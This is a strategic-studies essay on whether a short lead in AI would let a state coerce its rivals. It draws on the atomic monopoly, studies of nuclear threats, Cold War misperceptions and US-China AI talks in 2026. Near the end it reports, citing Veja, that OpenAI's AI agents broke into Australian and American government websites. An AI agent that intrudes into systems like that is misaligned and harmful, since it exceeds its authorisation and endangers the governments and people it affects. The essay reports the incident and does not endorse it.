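An expiring lead affects all four things A needs to coerce B: a capability it can use, a threat that B believes, a demand that B can meet, and enough time for B to decide and comply.

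A has to turn its better AI into a means of causing harm before the lead ends. If the lead lasts six months and A needs four to prepare, it has two months left to bargain.

A short lead has a mixed effect on the credibility of A's threat. As the lead runs out, A has more reason to carry out the threat because it may not get another chance. But B will soon be A's equal again and could retaliate then. B might also threaten A's data centres in return, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

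B must also expect that giving way will end the pressure. A short lead may help A a little, because six months gives it time for only a few demands. If A were going to stay stronger forever, B could expect each concession to bring another demand.

The largest obstacle to coercion during a short lead is that the target can wait for the lead to end. Suppose A has a six-month lead over B, during which its cyberattacks could inflict losses of 2 units a month, or 12 in total, and B could not hit back. A demands trade terms under which B would lose 1 unit a month. B would accept them if it could cancel them when the lead ends, because it would lose only 6 units. It would refuse permanent terms that made it lose 60 units altogether. A can therefore get either a temporary concession or a permanent one that takes less than 12 units from B. If A's lead were permanent, B would accept the permanent terms,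 because it would lose twice as much every month by refusing.

B can also stall. Suppose A demands a border district worth 8 to B. At the start, B would give it up to avoid losing 12. But if B can prolong the talks for three months while A holds off, A can then threaten a loss of only 6, and B refuses. A therefore has reason to set a short deadline, which gives both governments less time to correct a misunderstanding. The limit of 12 applies only to harm that builds up month by month. A threat to destroy a city in one day does not weaken as the lead runs out, as long as A can still carry it out.

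B may take back a temporary concession, so A would prefer one that outlasts its lead. Territory is a lasting concession because B would have to force out A's troops to recover it. A treaty lasts only as long as B has reasons to keep it. B can rebuild a dismantled AI programme if its researchers remain, though it will have lost time. But B loses more from a longer-lasting concession, so it has more reason to refuse the ones A most wants.

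### The atomic monopoly as a bargaining tool

After the Second World War, the United States tried to use its temporary lead in atomic weapons as diplomatic leverage, although few US officials expected the monopoly to end as soon as it did. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes went to London to negotiate peace treaties with Germany's former allies. According to the US Department of Energy's history of the period, he thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union more amenable. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote in his diary that Byrnes wanted "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket". The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The conference ended with little progress.

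Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, concludes from Stalin's cables to Molotov that Stalin saw toughness as the best way to reduce the bomb's diplomatic value. The United States and Britain refused to discuss treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until those countries had broader governments. Stalin told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania, and later added that they should not grieve if the conference failed. In December he told his colleagues that giving in to intimidation would achieve nothing serious with such partners. In private, though, he took the bomb seriously, and on 20 August he had put Lavrenty Beria, his longtime secret police chief, in charge of a committee to speed up the Soviet bomb project.

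The table compares some American aims with the results.

| American aim | Who already held what was at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broader governments in Romania and Bulgaria | The Soviet Union, whose army was there | Small changes in December 1945, which opened the way to Western recognition |
| Control of occupied Japan | The United States | Kept in practice, with a Soviet seat on an advisory council |
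| No Soviet trusteeship in Tripolitania, part of Libya | Britain | Achieved |
| International control of atomic energy | Nobody | A United Nations commission, but no system of control |

The United States mostly succeeded where it or Britain already held what was at stake, and gained little where the Soviet army held it. This suggests that who already held it mattered more than the bomb.

The most ambitious American aim was international control of atomic energy, which would have outlasted the American monopoly. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed introducing it in stages, and in December the Soviet Union agreed to set up a commission to work on this. TIME's *International Safety in a Package* lists the stages, with controls to keep atomic energy peaceful coming before the elimination of atomic weapons. Each stage had to succeed before the next began. In June 1946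 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. The Soviet Union complained that the proposals would perpetuate the American monopoly, and it was still rejecting them when it tested its own bomb in 1949. Accepting them would have meant abandoning its own bomb program while the United States still had bombs.

Stimson had proposed approaching Moscow directly with an offer to stop work on weapons if the Soviet Union did the same. He warned that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet distrust. Stalin's cables suggest Stimson was right about the distrust, but not that his offer would have succeeded. Stalin also wanted control of eastern Europe for reasons unrelated to the bomb.

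The American nuclear monopoly is only a partial test of coercion, because Byrnes hinted at the bomb but never threatened to use it, and the United States had very few bombs. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The Western powers supplied the city by air until the blockade ended in May 1949.

### Whether nuclear weapons make threats work

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) looked for a more general answer in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, using data on 210 compellent military threats made from 1918 to 2001. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. They also analyse these data in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book.

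Sechser and Fuhrmann found that threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for other states. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent. After allowing for conventional power, the stakes and other factors, the estimated chance of success was 29 percent with nuclear weapons and 41 percent without. That difference was not statistically significant, so the finding is that nuclear weapons did not help, rather than that they made threats less likely to succeed. The result was similar when they compared the sizes of arsenals, or when they also counted partial compliance and threats that needed only a little force as successes.

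*Standoffs* lists ten successful threats by nuclear-armed states in seven crises. Someone implied a nuclear attack in only two of those crises, Suez in 1956 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Its list of failed threats includes the American demand that Iran release the embassy hostages in 1979 and the British demand that Argentina leave the Falkland Islands in 1982. Neither list contains an American threat before 1961, so the study does not directly test what the United States could have gained by using its nuclear monopoly to make explicit threats.

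Sechser and Fuhrmann offer three explanations. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing what states usually demand, such as territory. Using them would bring severe political and diplomatic consequences. And the survival of the state making the threat is rarely at stake, so its target doubts that it would accept those consequences.

Other researchers think nuclear superiority does help. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) argues that a state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. Suppose a state would gain 10 if its rival backed down and lose 100 in a nuclear war. It could accept up to about a 9 percent risk of war. If superiority reduced its loss to 50, it could accept about 17 percent. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, which summarises his later analysis of 52 pairings of nuclear-armed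 states in crises, reports that superior states were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

Kroenig objects that some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's results imply that weaker states coerce better than stronger ones, which he finds implausible. They reply that about 85 percent of the crises in the database he used contain no coercive threat. It counts a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, for example, although the United States demanded nothing of the Soviet Union. It also counts wars won by force as successes, so it cannot show whether threats worked. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins et al., reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that his result depended heavily on how he classified cases and which statistical model he chose.

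Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies examined different situations. Most of the nuclear threats that Sechser and Fuhrmann studied were against states without nuclear weapons, while Kroenig studied crises between nuclear-armed states, whether or not anyone made a demand. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises follow several different logics, so results depend on the cases and methods a researcher chooses.

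The data may also be misleading. A state that expects to lose may give way before anyone threatens it, so explicit threats may mostly reach targets that are determined to resist. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for this and still found no nuclear advantage. But Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both sides have neglected the problem. They distinguish crises that states could have avoided from threats that take the target by surprise. A demand that followed a sudden AI breakthrough might surprise its target, in which case success rates from ordinary crises would be a poor guide.

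The evidence gives a leading state little reason to expect that superiority alone will win concessions, but it does not automatically apply to AI. An AI-assisted cyberattack could bring much less harm on the state that used it than a nuclear attack would, and better conventional forces could help a state seize what it demanded. Either would work only if the target could not respond with a much worse threat.

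### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

James Fearon argues in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that AGI, including superintelligence, would give a state little power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating that enemy's army. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it dangerous to invade, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up. A state that used AGI to become far richer would face the same obstacle in coercing a nuclear-armed rival, unless it could disarm the rival with a first strike or build an almost perfect defence.

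A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. If a rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, the attacker has only about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each. AGI might improve the odds, but Fearon thinks it couldn't reliably calculate them without a realistic test.

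A cyberattack on the rival's command system might disable many launchers at once, in which case the chances would not be independent. Fearon replies that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could also isolate its nuclear systems from outside networks and protect its radio messages with strong encryption and printed code tables.

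A defence would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably, along with large numbers of decoys. Even if it did, a rival could hide bombs in the defender's country or deliver them underwater. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because of American missile defences.

Fearon concludes that a crisis between nuclear powers resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. How much a side cares about the issue then matters at least as much as its conventional strength. A nuclear-armed state that lagged in AI could therefore resist demands that threatened its vital interests.

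Other writers fear that AI could threaten the forces a state relies on for retaliation. Better sensors and analysis might find submarines and mobile missiles that are now safe because nobody can track them. Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against existing forces. He expects the threatened state to respond, but thinks its response might be dangerous. He also thinks that in an intense crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear forces.

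A leader would need new sensors as well as better software to track submarines, and the sensors would probably take years to build and deploy. A six-month lead would usually end first. But defenders also need time to respond, so a cyberattack that needed no new hardware might work before they had protected their systems.

Fearon's argument is strong against the idea that AGI would let a state attack a nuclear power safely. It does not exclude a smaller advantage in bargaining, because by Kroenig's reasoning A could gain leverage by reducing the damage it expected. Suppose AI halves A's expected loss in a nuclear war and so raises the risk it will accept from 9 to 17 percent, as in the earlier example. If B has 30 at stake and would lose 100, it can accept about 23 percent, so A still has to back down first. If B had only 15 at stake, it could accept about 13 percent, so AI would change which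 side had to back down first. A short lead might therefore help A win minor disputes, but not force B to give up something vital.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even a nuclear monopoly would give a state much control over everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. He also notes that the United States, despite its military strength, could not impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq.

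### Pressure below the nuclear level

A leading state could still use cyberattacks to cause harm too small to justify a nuclear response. In 2026 leading AI developers restricted access to their strongest cyber models, and other developers were months behind. A government with access to such a model would have an advantage until others caught up. Weisiger thinks cyber conflict is the area where AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin. But he points out that no cyberattack has disabled a whole society, even in the war in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to use whatever cyber capabilities it had.

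A cyber capability is hard to bargain with because A has to convince B that it exists without showing B how to stop it. If A names the flaw that lets it into B's power grid, B can repair the flaw. A could prove its ability by causing a short blackout, but B would then start searching its other networks for flaws. Restricting access to a model makes it harder for rivals to copy but also leaves B less certain of what the model can do. Once B has an equally good model, B can use it to find the remaining flaws. If A had hidden malicious software in B's systems during its lead, A might keep some leverage until B found the software.

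Cyberattacks may be more useful for supporting a military operation than for making threats. Fearon thinks that if only one side could both protect its own systems and disable its enemy's communications and targeting, its conventional forces would be much more effective, at least for a short time. He also thinks AGI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear-armed rival did not consider vital, much as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh from opponents without nuclear weapons. China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, although it would be dangerous to assume that the United States considered Taiwan unimportant.

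When a lead is short, seizing something has an advantage over demanding it, because the target cannot defeat the plan by stalling. Even after the lead ends, the target has to force the former leader out to get back what it lost. A lead too short for coercion could therefore be long enough for a limited war, but only if the leader's armed forces could already use its AI.

### Fear of coercion as a cause of war

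Whether a laggard goes to war for fear of a stronger rival's demands depends largely on how long it expects the pressure to last. In the earlier example, B loses at most 12 by refusing every demand during a six-month lead. If it would lose 50 by going to war, it is better off enduring the pressure. If the lead were permanent and B expected to lose 60 by accepting its rival's terms, it might prefer war, provided it had a good enough chance of winning. Nuclear weapons would weaken this motive for war, because they let B refuse the worst demands.

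A short lead becomes much more dangerous if A demands that B close its AI project. Complying could make A's six-month lead permanent, so B would weigh the consequences of refusing against lasting subordination. B would probably refuse, and A would have to use force or back down before its lead ended. If B expected A to use force, it might attack first. B would have much less reason to attack if A demanded better trade terms during the same six months instead.

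## What rivals believe about the lead, and how they can be reassured

A laggard that fears its rival's demands has to guess how long the rival will stay ahead. Nobody can confirm that the lead is short-lived until it ends, and by then the laggard has already chosen whether to attack or wait.

In the earlier bargaining example, attacking was worth 3 to B, the laggard, and waiting at most 1 under a permanent lead or 3.43 under a one-year lead with a peaceful leader. Suppose B does not know which kind of lead it faces and thinks there is a probability q that it is permanent. Waiting is then worth at most

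3.43 − 2.43q.

This falls below 3 once q is above about 0.18. B therefore attacks if it sees a one-in-five chance that the lead is permanent and waits if it sees a one-in-ten chance, whether the lead would actually end within a year or never end.

### Whether past rounds are reassuring

Huntington thought that states constantly feared a decisive breakthrough although experience gave them little reason to. A Chinese official could take similar comfort from the history of AI models, since Chinese developers matched each of six successive American records, from o1 to GPT-5.3 Codex, within ten months. A rule devised by the mathematician Laplace gives a rough estimate of the chance that they will catch up again. If something has happened on all n occasions so far, the rule gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen next time. After six out of six, that is 7/8. This leaves a 12.5 percent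 chance that China fails to catch up next time, which is just low enough for B to wait in the example.

The rule assumes that the next round will resemble the earlier ones, but a government that fears recursive self-improvement believes it won't. The six records are also not six separate tests, because one Chinese model, Kimi K3, matched two of them. Huntington allowed one exception to his pattern, the American atomic monopoly, and that may be enough to make a military planner doubt the pattern. Past resets can probably persuade a government that ordinary progress will bring another round, but they give it much less reason to expect one after a kind of progress it has never seen.

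### Two windows that were not there

American governments twice misjudged a window during the Cold War. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Gaither committee, a group of outside advisers to President Eisenhower, warned in November that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground by 1959. In August 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Khrushchev encouraged this fear of a "missile gap" by boasting about missiles he did not have. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, though the real number was probably four.

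The United States thought it was falling behind the Soviet Union when it was well ahead. It responded by building missiles faster, keeping more bombers ready to take off, and stationing shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American forces were far stronger. Learning the truth calmed Washington, but announcing it exposed Soviet weakness, and in 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up for that weakness.

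The second alarm came in the late 1970s. Soviet missiles had become more accurate and carried more warheads, and critics of the government such as Paul Nitze feared that a single strike could soon destroy nearly all of America's roughly one thousand land-based missiles. They feared that the Soviet Union could then make demands that an American president would not dare refuse. Ronald Reagan campaigned on this "window of vulnerability" in 1980. But the land-based missiles carried only about a quarter of American strategic warheads, and most of the others were on submarines that the Soviet Union could not find.

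Robert Johnson, who had studied the Chinese bomb as a State Department planner, criticised the idea of a window of vulnerability in *Periods of Peril* (1983). He grouped it with the alarms of 1950 and 1957, arguing that each time Americans had worked out the worst that Soviet forces might be able to do but paid too little attention to whether Soviet leaders had any reason to try it. A presidential commission reached a similar conclusion about the missiles that year, because attacking all parts of the American force at once looked unworkable. The United States never really closed the window. It eventually put 50 new MX missiles in the same kind of silo that was supposed to be vulnerable, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

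The United States did not attack in either case, and both rivals had nuclear weapons, so the two episodes are mainly evidence of how easily governments imagine windows. The same sort of error did lead to war against a weaker country. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because it believed Iraq was hiding programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it found no active ones afterwards.

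### How uncertain signs can lead to mistaken attacks

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro use the invasion of Iraq as their main case in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Their model predicts peace under perfect observation, but that peace can break down if a state might finish a dangerous programme before its rival detects it. The rival knows this and may attack without firm evidence.

Suppose that B would lose 10 if A completed a secret programme, and that B could stop any programme by attacking, but would lose 4 by doing so. Without proof either way, B gains by attacking if it thinks the chance that A has a programme is above 40 percent. A's choices tend to push the chance towards that figure. If programmes were rarer, B would not attack without proof, so A would have more reason to start one. If they were more common, B would always attack, and A would gain nothing by building one. At 40 percent,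 six in ten of the attacks B makes without proof would hit a state with no programme.

When attacking is easier, more attacks are mistaken. If B lost only 2 by attacking, it would attack at a 20 percent chance, and eight in ten of these attacks would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro conclude more generally that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to use it against a rival that is not arming.

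AI seems to fit this model closely. Satellites can photograph data centres, and Brundage, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, expects governments to be able to estimate each other's computing power. But one country's firms may control chips in another country, and the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. Satellites also cannot detect better algorithms. B would therefore be able to locate the data centres long before it could tell whether it had a reason to strike them.

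In an open war between two nuclear powers, B would lose far more than 4, so it would need very strong evidence that A's project was dangerous before it attacked. If B lost only 0.5 through covert sabotage, it would gain by sabotaging any project that it thought had a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and 19 in 20 of its targets could be harmless. Each mistake would do less damage than a war, but A would still have to decide how to respond.

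A state may also fail to prove that it has nothing to hide. Saddam Hussein apparently left some doubt about whether he had weapons of mass destruction because he wanted Iran to fear them. AI developers have a commercial reason to sound close to a breakthrough, since investors finance most of their spending. A rival's intelligence service has to decide how much of what they say to believe.

### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

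Two chapters in Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether slow or fast progress would make these mistakes more likely. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the danger lies in a long period when everyone expects AGI but nobody can tell how close a rival is. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects AGI in 15 to 30 years and thinks a quicker arrival might be safer if governments can see signs of each other's progress, such as published test results and how much computing power they use. AGI might then help by predicting how a rival would interpret a threat or a troop movement.

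Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. He thinks the pace itself is the problem. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and hold the talks that made them workable, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before any human can intervene. And he thinks haste makes developers careless. Companies had sometimes held a model back for many months before releasing it, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test one.

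Faster progress shortens the dangerous period but could raise the chance of war in each year of it. A 20-year transition with a 1 percent chance of war each year has a total risk of about 18 percent. A two-year transition is safer only if the yearly chance stays below about 10 percent. Faster progress also gives less warning before power shifts, so in the bargaining model the rising state has less time to compensate its rival.

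Kreps's argument depends on states being transparent, and she accepts that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. The editors of the volume add that competitive pressure might make states less open. A fast race in secret would have the dangers both writers describe, so speed seems to help only if states are open first.

### What officials seem to believe

Public evidence of what either government expects from AGI is thin and mostly second-hand. According to CNAS, AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports agree Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They apparently regard the competition as gradual and think that applying AI widely matters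 as much as having the best model. A laggard with these beliefs expects another chance to catch up, so it has little reason to attack.

American officials seem to hold a different view. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that national security circles are mistaken to picture a sprint to AGI, with a clear finish line that one country will cross within a few years. Mazarr reports that American officials also assume the United States is ahead and can stay there. If these accounts are right, the leader takes the idea of a permanent lead more seriously than the laggard does.

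China might come to share that idea by listening to Americans. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that in November 2026 President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States led the world in superintelligence and would let nobody control or restrain it. His words are weaker evidence than they sound, because his administration uses "superintelligence" as its ordinary name for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the term. But a foreign analyst may not discount his words for that reason. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The researchers treated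 the company's abilities as an extension of the American state's.

Exercises offer some clues to how such beliefs could affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about a sudden AGI development. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the US government's usual procedures. That is worrying because those procedures bring out doubts, as the Joint Chiefs' 1963 review of plans against China did. In Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

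These results cannot show how often real governments would attack, because players in a game risk nothing and its designers decide what AI can do. They do make it plausible that a change in what a government believes about the lead could make it more likely to use force, even if the actual lead stays the same.

### Promising restraint

A leader can try to make its lead less threatening by promising not to abuse it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. Words alone prove little, since an aggressive government would say the same. Patell and Guest therefore look for commitments that would harm the United States if it broke them. For example, it could publicly pledge to respect other states' sovereignty, so that breaking the pledge would damage its reputation. It could also try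 to make itself unable to take the harmful action, which they call a foreclosure guarantee.

A promise of restraint is credible only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the gain. Otherwise, an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was dominant and then break its word. If AI did make the United States dominant, a bad reputation might hardly matter, because other states could no longer do much to punish it. Intentions can also change, because a different government may take office or the same leaders may want more once they can take it.

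A short lead reduces both problems, because a rival that expects to catch up has to trust the promise only until then. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that an American government would break its word, the promise would have a 90 percent chance of surviving a one-year lead but only a 12 percent chance of surviving a 20-year lead.

Patell and Guest also point out that rivals need not be fully convinced. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can make any state dominant, and a 60 percent chance that, if it can, that state will be A. If B attacks only when it sees more than an 18 percent chance of being crushed, it will wait as long as it thinks A is less than about 60 percent likely to abuse its dominance, and a modest promise could be enough to persuade it of that. But if B becomes convinced that A's lead is compounding, the first two probabilities rise and A's promise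 has to last much longer, so A's restraint is hardest to believe when B has the most reason to attack.

### Protecting AI projects and punishing attacks

In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Mueller compares three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects: protection, punishment and reassurance. Protection, such as hardening or dispersing data centres, makes an attack useless or nearly useless. Punishment threatens the attacker with harm in return, but it does not reduce the fear that motivates the attack. It also works badly against sabotage or assassination, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Reassurance, which for Mueller includes openness and agreements to share technology, makes peace more attractive.

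Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies mostly on protection, and borrows from the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled forces. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it. Resilience makes attacks on AI sites less useful, and counters to new weapons make a rival's lead less threatening. These counters might matter more for peace if China developed them too, because a laggard that could withstand the leader's new forces could accept staying behind for a while. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive AGI, both states probably already have some of this protection.

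The main objection is that hardening an industry takes years, and a rival that sees the work begin has a reason to strike before it ends, as Israel did at Osirak. Better protection for A's data centres also leaves B just as afraid of the systems A trains in them. If B can no longer delay A by sabotage and still expects A's lead to be permanent, it must either give way or escalate.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, which is nearly the reverse of MAIM. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he would add better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and wide protection of society against AI-enabled attacks. He is confident largely because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many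 small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment makes one state dominant. He accepts that governments might behave dangerously if they believed otherwise, whether or not they were right.

### Sharing the technology or its benefits

Sharing technology would shorten the lead, because B would gain as much from being given A's best model as from stealing it. Sharing only the benefits, such as cheap access to A's systems or part of the income they produce, would leave the lead unchanged but make it less threatening.

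If A shares the benefits of its AI, it can stop once it is stronger, so B has to trust A much as it would under a promise of restraint. Sharing the model itself is far more convincing because A cannot take it back, but B could use the model against A's networks within days. If A feared B, it would probably offer benefits, but B would probably want the model.

American policy is moving away from both. CNAS recommends that the United States keep its technology from helping Chinese AI development and prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first.

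States could instead share information about what they are building. Brundage proposes independent audits of AI systems, visits to research facilities and advance notice of major new models. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel with common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would distinguish military AI from civilian AI. These measures would make a lead less threatening if they showed that the leader was not using it to build weapons. But military and civilian AI are often the same. A model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair them or attack someone else, and an inspector who could tell the difference might also learn how the model works.

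### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In 2026, the United States and China began to set up ways to discuss such questions. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and agreed in Washington in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents.

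On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day (Veja, *O pedido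 de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

An incident channel might prevent a mistaken response, though it does not shorten a lead or make an attack useless. Veja mentions that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Australian and American government websites. If one broke into a Chinese military network, Washington could use the channel to say that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe this, since a government that had ordered it would say the same. Because the channel deals with what A is doing now, it could help avert retaliation or a pre-emptive attack. It is less useful to a government that fears what A will be able to do in three years.

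Human control over military decisions would make a lead slightly less threatening by reducing the risk of Brundage's flash war. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, and the new understanding covers much more, if both sides read it the same way. But neither side can easily inspect the other's military software, and a human can still order a first strike.

Exchanging testing methods could do more to correct beliefs about the lead, because common tests would help both governments judge how large it was. But if the tests showed that the American lead was larger than Beijing had thought, they might alarm Beijing, as Gilpatric's speech alarmed Moscow in 1961.

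Other American policies could undo some of the reassurance. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips among the main unresolved disputes. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the improved relations. If the restrictions work, the United States will have to use the dialogue to reassure China about a longer American lead.
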